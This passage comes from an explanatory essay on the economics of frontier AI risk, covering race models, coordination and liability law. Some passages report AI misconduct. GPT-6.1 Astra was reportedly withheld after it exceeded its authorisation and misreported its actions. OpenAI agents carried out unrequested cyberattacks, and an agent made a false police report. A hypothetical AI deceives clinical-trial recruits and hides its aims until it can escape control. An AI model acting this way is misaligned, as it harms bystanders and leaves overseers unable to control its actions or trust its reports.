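| Industrial | 4.00 | 1.98 | 1.22 |
| Financial services | 4.00 | 1.84 | 0.26 |
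| Healthcare | 4.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

The financial firm uses less than half as much AI as it would without the risk, but about seven times as much as would be best for society. Choi assumes that a breach harms outsiders as much as it harms the firm, so the firm bears half of the damage. If a regulator could also choose the firm's security spending, the best level of AI use would rise to 0.53, because better-protected AI does less harm.

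These figures illustrate the model and do not describe real firms. Choi based the relative size of the damage on IBM's estimates of what data breaches cost in each industry, but the harm to outsiders is an assumption.

In Choi's model, outsiders also bear part of the damage and get none of the benefit. In the two-share test's terms, the firm captures 100% of the gains and bears less than 100% of the losses, so it is bound to use too much AI. If every dollar of productivity the financial firm gained also brought other people a dollar, the best level for society would be about 2.13, and the firm's 1.84 would be slightly too low. The model shows that a firm can cut back and still take too much risk, but whether real firms still take too much risk after cutting back depends on how much other people gain.

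### Mistakes to look for

The easiest mistake is to count damages twice. Adding the firm's $500 billion payment to the victims' $5 trillion loss would lower the calculated value of the release to the world from −$65 billion to −$95 billion. Choi avoids this by starting with the firm's profit, net of its own loss, and subtracting only the harm to outsiders.

The gain and the risk must also come from comparing the same two choices. The hypothetical company's $50 billion gain is the difference between releasing now and releasing in six months. Using the full $120 billion from releasing now would compare the gain with never releasing, but the risk with releasing in six months. This would raise the company's apparent break-even probability from 9.1% to 19.4%.

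A similar mismatch can arise when the two figures cover different places or groups of people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare the benefit to American consumers with revenue from consumers worldwide, because they had no reliable figure for American revenue alone. They acknowledge this and treat the worldwide figure as an upper limit. That works for their purpose, since American revenue must be lower, but the result is not an exact share of gains captured. The comparison also leaves out what businesses pay for AI, although almost half of the people surveyed use it at work.

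Finally, p must be the risk that the release adds, not the total risk. If the release raises the chance of a catastrophe from 2% to 8%, p is 6%. Using 8% would lower the value to the world from −$65 billion to −$170 billion, overstating the harm. The same error can hide a conflict between the company's interests and the world's. With a 10% estimate of the risk from all of AI, the company's expected payoff would be −$5 billion, so self-interest would appear to prevent the release. With the 6% that the release adds, the company would go ahead.

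## How competition between developers changes the calculation

So far, the company's calculation has assumed that if it waits, nobody else will release an equally dangerous model. If a rival is about to do so, waiting may not prevent the catastrophe, and the company has less reason to count it as a cost of releasing.

Suppose the rival's model has the same hidden flaw as the company's, so the risk is 6% whether one of them releases or both do. A catastrophe would cost the company its full $500 billion, whoever caused it. If the rival is certain to release, the company faces an expected loss of $30 billion whether it releases or waits, so the loss drops out of the comparison. Releasing is then worth $47 billion more than waiting, instead of $17 billion more. If q is the probability that the rival releases anyway, the highest risk at which the company would release becomes:

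break-even risk = Gf / (Gf + (1 − q) × A)

This is 9.1% if the rival is certain to wait, 16.7% if q is 50%, and 50% if q is 90%.

If the rival's model would bring the world the same benefits and the same danger, the company's own release changes little for the world. Each company can truthfully say this of its own model, but together the two releases leave the world $65 billion worse off than if both had waited.

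The companies can also harm themselves. In the next table, a company that releases alone gains $50 billion if nothing goes wrong and takes $20 billion of business from the other. If both release, each gains only $10 billion. The table's figures are the company's expected payoffs at a 6% risk.

| | Rival waits | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| Company waits | 0 | −$48.8 billion |
| Company releases | +$17 billion | −$20.6 billion |

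Whatever the rival does, the company is better off releasing. The rival faces the same choice, so both release and each expects to lose $20.6 billion, although neither would lose anything if both waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

### Tan's model of a race

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) studies a race between two players to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the mental work people can. The players could be companies, but Tan mostly has the United States and China in mind. The player that releases AGI first is the leader, and the other is the follower.

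| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| V | Value of AGI to the players if it is safe | Varies |
| S | Share of that value that the follower gets | 0 |
| π | Probability that AGI is safe | 0.9 |
| D | Loss to each player in a catastrophe | 1,000 |
| I | Leader's cost of releasing | 10 |

The expected payoffs are:

leader = (1 − S) × π × V − (1 − π) × D − I

follower = S × π × V − (1 − π) × D

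If V is 60, the leader expects 54 − 100 − 10 = −56 and the follower expects −100, so each player would rather lead than follow.

Tan assumes that the race ends when leading becomes as good as following. Setting the two payoffs equal, (1 − π) × D appears on both sides and cancels. What remains is the threshold for pre-emptive release, the value of V above which a player releases to stop the other from getting there first:

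V = I / ((1 − 2S) × π) = 10 / 0.9 = 11

A player with no rival would compare releasing with doing nothing, which is worth zero. It would release only if the leader's payoff were positive. The threshold for profitable release is therefore:

V = (I + (1 − π) × D) / ((1 − S) × π) = 110 / 0.9 = 122

Tan also calculates when a planner who adds the two players' payoffs together would release. The planner counts D twice, once for each player:

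V = (I + 2 × (1 − π) × D) / π = 210 / 0.9 = 233

When V is between 11 and 122, players release AGI even though they expect to lose by it. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". A worse catastrophe makes it wider:

| Loss to each player (D) | Pre-emptive release above | Profitable release above | Planner releases above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11 | 22 | 33 |
| 1,000 | 11 | 122 | 233 |
| 10,000 | 11 | 1,122 | 2,233 |

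Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A country that refrains from a first strike survives if its enemy refrains too, so the harm from a nuclear war counts against striking but not against waiting. A more destructive war therefore makes a first strike less attractive.

Tan's printed condition for when the region exists still contains V, apparently by a slip, since neither of the thresholds that mark its edges depends on V. The correct condition follows from requiring the pre-emptive threshold to be below the profitable one. Cancelling π and multiplying out the denominators gives:

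I × (1 − S) < (1 − 2S) × (I + (1 − π) × D)

Subtracting I × (1 − 2S) from both sides leaves S × I on the left, so:

D > S × I / ((1 − 2S) × (1 − π))

This holds as long as S is below one half. If the follower gets nothing, any loss above zero creates the region. If the follower gets 40% of the value, D must exceed 200. With D at 1,000, the region disappears only when the follower's share reaches about 48%.

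A larger follower's share also raises the pre-emptive threshold, from 11 when S is zero to 56 when S is 40%. Tan thinks S is close to zero because AGI would let its owner dominate everyone else. That may be true of AGI, but not of an ordinary release today, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have paying customers at the same time. His remedies depend on changing these payoffs, for example by giving the follower a larger share.

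Tan's planner counts only the two players' gains and losses. In the invented case, the world loses ten times as much as the company in a catastrophe and gains five times as much if all goes well. If the same proportions applied here, a planner for the whole world would release when V exceeded 1,010 / 4.5 = 224, which is close to Tan's 233 only by coincidence. If only the players gained, the threshold would be 1,122.

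### Whether restraint makes the eventual release safer

D cancels only if a catastrophe is equally likely whoever leads. If one player's restraint gives researchers more time, or persuades the other player to be more careful, the eventual release will be safer. Call the improvement Δ (delta), the amount by which restraint raises the probability that AGI is safe. With S at zero, the follower now expects to lose (1 − π − Δ) × D, and the pre-emptive threshold becomes:

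V = (I + Δ × D) / π

The calculation again includes the loss, multiplied by the amount of risk that restraint removes. Removing one percentage point of risk doubles the threshold from 11 to 22, and removing five raises it to 67. If restraint removes all ten, the threshold is 122, the same as for a player with no rival.

Tan assumes that safety research makes AGI safer over time, with each extra year helping less than the last. If research removes about 39% of the remaining risk each year, a one-year delay would cut a 10% risk to 6.1% and raise the pre-emptive threshold to 55. But he compares the leader and the follower at the same moment, so his comparison leaves out the safety gained from a delay. Whether his result applies therefore depends on whether holding back delays the first release or only changes who makes it. A developer can delay the first release by several months if its closest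 rival is a year behind, but not if that rival is ready today.

Grace (2023) lists differences between AI and a simple arms race. Two of them affect Δ: how much safety improves when progress is slower, and how much one developer's safety work benefits everyone. A company that publishes a better way of testing models can make its rival's release safer even if the rival wins the race.

The loss also has to be the same for both companies. This is true of extinction but not of the catastrophe in the invented case, because a court could take the assets of the company that caused it but not the other's. If a catastrophe caused by a rival would cost the company only $200 billion, in lost customers and stricter regulation, then waiting protects the other $300 billion even when the rival is certain to release. Releasing is then worth $29 billion more than waiting, instead of $47 billion more. The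 effect would be the opposite if the company were less likely to be sued than to be bankrupted by a rival's mistake, but it is hard to think of a realistic example.

### Developers that think they are safer

The reverse case is a developer that believes its rival would be more careless. Holding back then seems to make a catastrophe more likely, so Δ is negative and a larger D makes the developer more eager to release. With S at zero, Tan gives the advantage of leading over following as:

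leader − follower = π(own) × V − I + D × (π(own) − π(rival))

He calls the last term the "saviour premium". If a developer thinks its own AGI has a 90% chance of being safe and its rival's has an 89% chance, the premium is 10, which cancels the expected loss from releasing. The pre-emptive threshold then falls from 11 to zero, so the developer would release even a worthless system to keep its rival from releasing first.

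Such a developer may be right. If the invented company's model carries a 6% risk and would replace a rival's model that carries 8%, the release cuts the risk by two percentage points, which reduces the expected harm by $105 billion. But the rival may still release its model later, and the total risk is then 13.5% if the two risks are independent. Each developer may also believe that it is the safer one, though at most one can be right. The more overconfident developer is likely to release first, as in the unilateralist's curse.

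Tan attributes this reasoning to the heads of several AI companies, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) denies that his strategy means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". He wants a "race to the top", in which one company's good practices put pressure on the rest. For example, when recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

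If this works, Anthropic's presence makes rivals' releases safer. Amodei concedes that the strategy works better for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the strategy therefore pushes other companies to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices. He also considers even Anthropic's practices badly inadequate. The recruiting story is evidence that rivals copy some practices, but it does not show that the copying reduces risk by more than the faster race adds.

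### Speed, safety and the number of firms

In Tan's main model, a player decides only when to release, but real developers also decide how much to spend on safety. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman showed in *Racing to the precipice* (2016) that teams racing to build the first powerful AI have reason to skimp on safety, and that more teams, or better knowledge of each other's progress, can make this worse.

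Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that each divide limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety lowers the risk of "doom" but slows the firm down. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous.

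A simple lottery, in which each firm's chance of winning equals its share of the total speed, helps explain why. If one of two equal firms becomes 10% faster, its chance rises from 50% to 52.4%. With ten firms, the same improvement raises its chance from 10% to 10.9%, a little over a third of the gain with two. But if only the winner's AGI matters, a firm's carelessness does harm only when that firm wins, which happens a fifth as often with ten firms as with two. Going from two firms to ten therefore reduces the expected harm from a firm's cutting safety more than it reduces the benefit, so speed is more tempting in the larger field.

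Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical number of firms, below which a firm expects to gain from achieving AGI. When more firms compete, the risk is so high that a firm expects to lose even if it wins, yet the firms keep racing. In the invented case, a company with $50 billion to gain and $500 billion to lose passes that point when competition pushes the risk above 9.1%. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where Bueno de Mesquita is dean, quotes Dziuda's explanation: "Because other firms are racing." A catastrophe would also hurt a firm that had dropped out, so each firm may as well try to win.

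Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also raises the risk when there are more firms than the critical number, but can lower it when there are fewer, because developers can do more safety work while still progressing faster. The difference probably arises because a firm that expects AGI to be valuable has something to protect, whereas a firm that expects a loss races mainly to avoid coming second. Restricting computing power could therefore make a race between two or three companies more dangerous, even if it would make a race between twenty safer.

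A firm can sometimes benefit from committing to go slowly. If rivals believe the commitment, they have less reason to hurry and may slow down too, which can leave every firm better off. In Tan's account, by contrast, a player who holds back simply becomes the follower.

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025), an earlier paper by one of the three economists, reaches the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors. It finds that two competitors are usually the worst case when the prize is small compared with the catastrophe, and that adding more makes them less reckless. In this model every developer puts its technology to use, and the least careful one determines the risk for all. A developer's carelessness is then as dangerous with ten developers as with two, but it adds less to that developer's chance of winning.

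Which model fits better depends on the catastrophe. If the first AGI would prevent all later ones, only the winner's safety matters, as in the lottery above. If many companies' models are in use at once and any of them could help a terrorist build a weapon, Polborn's earlier model fits better. Regulators therefore can't assume that fewer developers would always be safer, although in both models a single developer would be more careful than two.

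### Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma

Some critics think a race is avoidable, and that calling it unavoidable may help to cause one. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 blog post, argues that when the risks are high enough, the race is a stag hunt, a game in which each player prefers to wait if the other waits and to race if the other races. The name comes from a story about two hunters who can catch a stag if they cooperate, but who will each chase a rabbit if they expect the other to give up on the stag.

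Raising the risk in the two-company example from 6% to 12% has this effect:

| | Rival waits | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| Company waits | 0 | −$77.6 billion |
| Company releases | −$16 billion | −$51.2 billion |

A company now prefers to wait if it is confident that its rival will wait too. An agreement could hold without penalties, because neither side would gain by breaking it. But a company that expects its rival to release would still release first, so the two could race by mistake.

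According to the post, the game changes when the risk of doom reaches a player's break-even probability, above which someone who could release alone would not want to. This probability is 9.1% for the invented company. It is 10% if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if doom is 99 times as bad. The post uses these figures to answer the claim that an agreement to stop building AGI could work only if the risk were well above 50%.

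Companies may be much harder to persuade than this suggests, because they do not count the whole loss. For the invented company, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt at a 9.1% risk, even if the catastrophe is extinction. If two governments each counted a gain of $250 billion and a loss of $5 trillion, the change would come at 4.76%. At a 6% risk, the governments would therefore be in a stag hunt, while the companies would still be in a prisoner's dilemma.

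Tan's model contains both games. He compares leading with following but leaves out a third possibility, that neither player ever releases AGI. If that is worth zero to both, and each has an even chance of leading when both race, his thresholds separate four situations:

| Value of AGI (V) | What each player prefers | Type of game |
|---|---|---|
| Below 11 | Never to release first | No race |
| 11 to 122 | To release only if the other would | Stag hunt |
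| 122 to 233 | To release whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither did | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Above 233 | To release, and a race is better for both than no AGI | No dilemma |

The suicide region is therefore the range in which an agreement to wait could hold without penalties. Tan would reply that the race has already begun, so each player must expect the other to continue. He makes this point about a 2025 RAND study in which Abraham, Kavner and Moon considered players who had not yet started racing. They found that cooperation can be stable when the expected harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. The disagreement is largely about whether a player can still be confident that the other will stop. The blog post also describes verification and assurance as the hard part of any agreement.

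The philosopher Toby Ord argues in the unpublished article *AI races* that companies are unlikely to end up racing with very little safety, because other arrangements would be better for all of them. For example, they could choose at random who drops out, or just agree to publish their safety research. In the two-company example at a 6% risk, tossing a coin to decide who releases would give each company an average payoff of −$15.9 billion, compared with −$20.6 billion if both release. If the winner could use the extra time to cut the risk to 2%, the average would rise to +$4.7 billion.

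If companies agreed to settle the race with a coin toss, the loser would still be better off breaking the agreement. The toss would therefore need a binding contract, which competition law may forbid. Ord shows that a reckless race wastes something the companies could share, but companies sometimes fail to avoid such waste. Oil producers with a common field, for example, could not agree on how to use it.

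Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, took the shared danger seriously despite the race with Germany. Polborn quotes his reaction to hearing that a bomb might ignite the oceans: "Better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than risk ending humanity. Compton later decided to stop the project if the chance was above about three in a million, and did not reason that Germany would take the same risk anyway. Calculations put the chance slightly lower, so he never had to choose, though Polborn thinks nobody could have known the chance that precisely.

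### What developers did in autumn 2026

Developers can hold back a finished model despite competition. In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, the model did worse than the previous one on two tests, which measured whether it stayed within what it was authorised to do and whether it reported its actions accurately.

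OpenAI probably gave up only an improvement over products it was already selling, though, rather than a whole generation of AI. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) notes that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month and two more GPT-6 models the week before. Customers also don't want an assistant that deceives them, so a company that cared only about its own payoff might have made the same decision. The case shows that competition does not always force a release, but it is weak evidence of whether OpenAI would hold back a model that was profitable for it and dangerous for others.

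Anthropic's delay in training its next model is a better test, since the company says no incident forced the delay. In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic moved the start from November to January to improve security and alignment. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff to safety-related projects.

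The delay may do little to slow the arrival of dangerous AI. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. Anthropic has stopped one training run but not its other research. He expects a longer delay from its experiment of waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable AI. If that continued throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, put the resulting delay to superintelligence at 37 days. Both estimates come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, so they are not independent.

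The race models also predict a short delay from a developer with a small lead. Tan notes that a player who knows its rival cannot release for some time can ignore the race and weigh only its own gains and losses. Six weeks fits within a lead of a few months. One reader of StanislavKrym's post suggested a less flattering explanation, that Anthropic might have just finished training other models and would have used its computers for later stages of their development anyway. Outsiders can't rule this out, but it is harder to argue that Anthropic would have moved 100 staff anyway.

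Tan predicts that a small AI disaster would not slow the race by itself, and might speed it up among developers who think they are safer than their rivals. An incident in 2026 partly tests this prediction. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes how a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. When Amodei called on the industry to slow down in September, his two reasons were this incident and how quickly AI was improving its own development. That counts somewhat against Tan's prediction. But Tan also says a warning could work if it led people to change the incentives, and Amodei's main request was for coordination between companies and governments.

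In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of AI development. *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026) reports that when Dario Amodei of Anthropic made a similar call in September, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells chips to the competitors, had disagreed two days earlier.

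Bueno de Mesquita argues in the UChicago Harris article that even a purely self-interested developer can support common rules, because rules that bind every firm relieve each one of the pressure to cut safety. Amodei writes that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". In the two-company example, a rule that made both companies wait would raise each one's expected payoff from −$20.6 billion to zero.

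The companies might want such a rule even when the world would be better off without it. If both release, each gains only $10 billion, because competition passes most of the benefit to customers. They would therefore prefer a joint ban at any risk above about 2%, although the world gains from a release at any risk below 4.76%. At a 3% risk, the ban would save each company $5.3 billion and cost the world $92.5 billion.

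## Making developers pay through liability law

Courts can also change a developer's calculation by making it pay the people it harms. This can work before anything goes wrong, because a company that expects to pay for an accident will count it as a cost. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing an accident that costs outsiders $10 billion, and a $60 million precaution would remove that chance. The precaution would be a waste of the company's money if it never had to pay for the accident. But if it had to pay in full, the precaution would save it $100 million on average, so it would take the precaution even if the government didn't know that the precaution existed.

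### Negligence and strict liability

Courts decide most accident cases under one of two rules. Under negligence, the victim has to prove that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Under strict liability, the company pays even if it was careful. American courts apply strict liability to unusual activities that remain very dangerous even when people are careful. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil cites blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger as examples, and thinks courts should treat frontier AI development the same way.

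In negligence cases, courts usually look for a few familiar mistakes. If someone hits a pedestrian with a large SUV, the court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, not whether the driver needed such a big car or whether the trip was worth the danger to other people. Weil expects courts to treat AI similarly. If a developer does the usual safety training and testing, and a criminal then gets round the safeguards and uses the model for a huge internet scam, the developer probably won't have to pay, even if its engineers knew the safeguards might fail.

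The most useful precaution in AI development may be one that no court could identify. Engineers might suspect that another month of an unusual test would find a dangerous flaw, but a victim suing for negligence would struggle to prove that a reasonable company would have run a test that no other company runs. Courts are also unlikely to find that reasonable care required holding the model back. Under strict liability, the victim doesn't have to identify the missing test, and the company has a reason to look for it because it will have to pay if the flaw causes harm.

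Suppose the invented company's $500 billion loss in a catastrophe would be entirely damages, and that the company has taken every precaution a court would expect but the risk is still 6%. Under negligence it would owe nothing, so its expected payoff from releasing would be 0.94 × $50 billion, or $47 billion, and would stay positive at any risk below 100%. Under strict liability its expected payoff would be $17 billion, and it would not release if the risk were above 9.1%.

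### Where the incentive stops

Neither rule can take more from a company than it has. In Shavell's model of the judgment-proof problem, a company under strict liability chooses the level of care that makes this sum as small as possible:

cost of care + probability of an accident × what the company would have to pay

The level of care that is best for society comes from the same sum, with the whole harm in place of the company's payment. The two sums are equal as long as the company can pay for all the harm. Once the harm exceeds A, the most the company can lose, further harm raises society's sum but not the company's.

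The hypothetical company therefore still refuses to pay $20 billion for testing that would halve its 6% risk. The testing would save it only $15 billion in expected damages and add $1.5 billion to its expected gain, no matter how large the catastrophe is.

Shavell found that a negligence rule can reduce this problem. If a court would count the testing as reasonable care, a company that does it owes no damages. The company then saves the whole $30 billion of expected damages instead of half, so the testing is worth its price. This works only for precautions that courts recognise, however, and Shavell assumed that care takes effort rather than money. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that companies take more care under strict liability when care costs money, as safety testing does, so negligence won't always have the advantage.

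Shavell also considers criminal penalties, since people who have no more money to lose may still fear prison. He notes that criminal penalties are expensive for society. Like damages, they also depend on a working court system after the catastrophe.

### Weil's punitive damages

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate. He proposes charging developers for that risk earlier, when an AI system causes an accident that its developer can pay for. Courts would do this through punitive damages, which they award on top of compensation for the victim's losses.

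One of his examples is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives some into taking part, and they suffer terrible side effects. Nobody wanted the system to do this. When the developer released the model, it could not have ruled out that the system was more capable and would hide its aims until it could do much more damage.

The proposal has four steps:

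1. Courts apply strict liability, so the victims don't have to prove negligence.
2. The company pays for the harm that the accident did.
3. The court estimates the uncompensable harm that the company was risking when it trained or released the system.
4. The court adds punitive damages, set so that a company deciding whether to release would expect to pay for that risk too.

Suppose a release has a 0.01% chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe, for which no court could collect anything. The expected cost is 0.01% × $10 trillion = $1 billion. The release also has a 2% chance of causing a payable accident of a related kind. For the company to expect to pay $1 billion, the punitive damages in each such accident must be:

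punitive damages = expected uncompensable harm / probability of a payable accident = $1 billion / 0.02 = $50 billion

The company now faces a 2% chance of losing $50 billion, an expected loss of $1 billion. It therefore has a reason to spend up to $1 billion to remove the danger, although no court will ever hear a case about the catastrophe itself.

An accident may have several victims, so the court also has to divide the money. *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, also by Weil, gives a formula for each victim's award:

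punitive damages = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the expected uncompensable harm, here $1 billion. CP is the victim's own loss, and CT is the total compensable harm expected from the release. If the accident had a 2% chance of happening and cost a single victim $200 million, CT is $4 million and CP / CT is 50. With the last bracket equal to 1, the formula gives the same $50 billion.

Weil's explanation of CT is inconsistent, though. He defines it as expected harm but later suggests that courts need only estimate the harm the system has actually done. The proposal works only with the first definition. If courts used the actual harm, which is $200 million in this example, CP / CT would be 1 and the award would be $1 billion. A company deciding whether to release the system would then expect to pay only $20 million for a risk that costs the world $1 billion.

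The last bracket adjusts the award for how closely the accident is connected to the catastrophe. If precautions that halve the victim's expected harm also halve the risk of catastrophe, EP is 1. If they cut that risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2. EA is the same measure averaged over all the payable harms. An accident whose EP is twice the average therefore carries twice the punitive damages, so the company has the most reason to prevent accidents that share causes with a catastrophe.

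Under the formula, a company also generally can't reduce its expected payment by preventing small accidents while leaving the larger danger alone. If it halves the chance of the accident from 2% to 1% without making a catastrophe less likely, the award doubles to $100 billion and the company still expects to pay $1 billion. It would avoid paying only by preventing every accident that could lead to an award.

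Charging a developer for all the harm it might cause can also make it too cautious. If the invented company expected to pay for the full $5 trillion, it would release only at a risk below 50/5,050, or about 1%, well under the world's threshold of 4.76%. Weil answers a similar objection by arguing that if faster AI development is worth its risks, developers and their customers should be willing to pay for those risks through higher prices. But some of the benefits go to people who pay the developer nothing, and competition keeps prices below what many customers would pay. Under the two-share test, a court should charge the invented company for only a fifth of the harm.

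### When punitive damages fail

Weil's method requires accidents whose damages a developer can pay to be much more common than catastrophes. Weil calculates that with 1,000 such accidents for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover harms 1,000 times as large as the largest insurable harm. With only ten, punitive damages probably can't deter the most extreme risks.

The table shows the punitive damages that courts would have to award for each accident in the example above and in the invented release. In the invented release, the company can pay $500 billion of the $5 trillion, so the expected uncompensable harm is 6% × $4.5 trillion = $270 billion.

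| Chance of a payable accident | Expected uncompensable harm of $1 billion | Expected uncompensable harm of $270 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 54% | $1.9 billion | $500 billion |
| 10% | $10 billion | $2.7 trillion |
| 2% | $50 billion | $13.5 trillion |
| 0.1% | $1 trillion | $270 trillion |

The invented company can pay at most $500 billion, so punitive damages work for its own release only if an accident it can pay for is at least 54% likely. For the smaller risk, a 0.2% chance would be enough. Punitive damages are therefore best suited to risks where catastrophe is very unlikely but smaller warning accidents are frequent.

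Some dangers do seem to come with frequent warnings. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which opened a lawsuit against five AI companies, lists several recent incidents, including the cyberattack by OpenAI's agents, an attempt to hack a university's digital library and an AI agent's false report to the Philadelphia police. Under Weil's proposal, victims of incidents like these could claim punitive damages for the larger risk.

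There may be no such warning before a model helps someone make a biological weapon, because the first successful attempt could be the catastrophe. The same is true of an AI system that behaves well until it can escape human control. Developers that expect few warnings will also expect to pay few punitive damages, so the incentive is weakest for some of the worst dangers.

The award can also exceed what the company is worth. If a start-up worth $10 billion caused the accident in the first example, the victims could collect at most $10 billion of the $50 billion. The start-up's expected loss would then be $200 million, a fifth of the $1 billion expected harm. Compulsory insurance could close some of this gap.

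Even if the developer is rich and there are plenty of warnings, a court would have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that didn't happen. Weil suggests testing the model to estimate, for each way a catastrophe could happen, the chance that the model is capable of causing it and the chance that it would do so if capable. If these are 10% and 0.1%, the risk is 0.01%, as in the example. But if one expert estimates 5% and 0.02% and another estimates 20% and 0.5%, the first expert's figures lead to punitive damages of $5 billion and the second's to $500 billion.

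Weil accepts that there may be no single correct estimate. He would let the jury choose any estimate that a reasonable person could have reached before the release. The jury could not treat the accident as a reason to raise its estimate, since the company didn't know it would happen when it decided to release the model. Jurors may find it difficult to disregard the accident after hearing about it for weeks.

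Other lawyers give liability a smaller role. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung want tort law, the law of compensation for wrongs, to serve mainly as a "gap-filler" until governments regulate frontier AI. Weil (2024) replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability directly addresses the main problem, which is that developers put other people at risk. He has the better argument about accidents that companies can pay for. The two sides disagree less about catastrophes without warnings, since Weil says governments may need to approve models before release in such cases.

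### Whether the developer or the deployer should pay

Many accidents will involve both a developer and a deployer, a business that uses the developer's model in its own product. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that sells access to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer customers. The chatbot sometimes gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, which costs the agency money. The developer and the agencies can all spend money to make the chatbot safer.

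If the law moves some of the existing liability from the agencies to the developer, the developer passes it on through higher fees. Suppose an agency pays $10,000 a year in claims and a new law makes the developer pay $6,000 of that. The developer then raises the agency's fee by $6,000. In Tsoy's model, every company makes the same profit and spends the same amount on safety as before.

Adding new liability, for harms that nobody paid for before, can raise or lower safety spending. It makes preventing accidents more valuable, but it also makes the whole business less profitable, so companies sell less and have less reason to invest. The effect depends on whether this product rises or falls:

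room for profit × cost of accidents that safety work can prevent

Suppose the room for profit is 50 and preventable accidents cost 1, so their product is 50. A new law adds 5 to the cost of accidents that safety work cannot prevent, which cuts the room for profit to 45. If the law also adds 1 to the cost of preventable accidents, the product rises to 45 × 2 = 90 and companies spend more on safety. If it adds only 0.05, the product falls to 45 × 1.05 = 47.25 and they spend less. Liability for AI accidents therefore improves safety most when developers know how to prevent them.

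Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophes, and the result about fees assumes that whoever is liable can pay. Suppose a deployer that owns $100 million uses a model with a 1% chance of causing a $10 billion accident. The expected harm is $100 million. If only the deployer is liable, its expected loss is $1 million, so it will pay the developer very little extra for a safer model. If a developer with $500 billion is liable instead, its expected loss is the full $100 million. It may hardly matter which company is liable for small accidents, but the law should make the company with the most money liable for large ones.

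Making only deployers liable could also encourage developers to leave the most dangerous uses of their models to small firms. To avoid liability, large companies in other hazardous industries have sometimes bought risky inputs from suppliers with few assets.

### The law at the end of 2026

The United States has no federal law that assigns liability for an AI catastrophe. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that Congress has stopped short of regulating AI, though that may change now that Democrats have won control. Victims therefore rely mostly on state tort law, where negligence is their clearest route to compensation. In California, since January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot avoid liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously.

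The European Union has gone further towards strict liability. Its new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, and is due to apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Victims won't have to prove negligence, but they will have to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused their injury. That may be hard when even the developer can't fully explain why a model acted as it did.

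Weil's proposal would need new law in the United States, where courts generally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct and have no precedent for basing an award on a catastrophe that never happened. In 2003 the Supreme Court also warned that few punitive awards of ten or more times the victim's compensation would be constitutional. The $50 billion award for a $200 million accident is 250 times the compensation. A legislature could drop the requirement of recklessness, but it could not simply override a constitutional limit.

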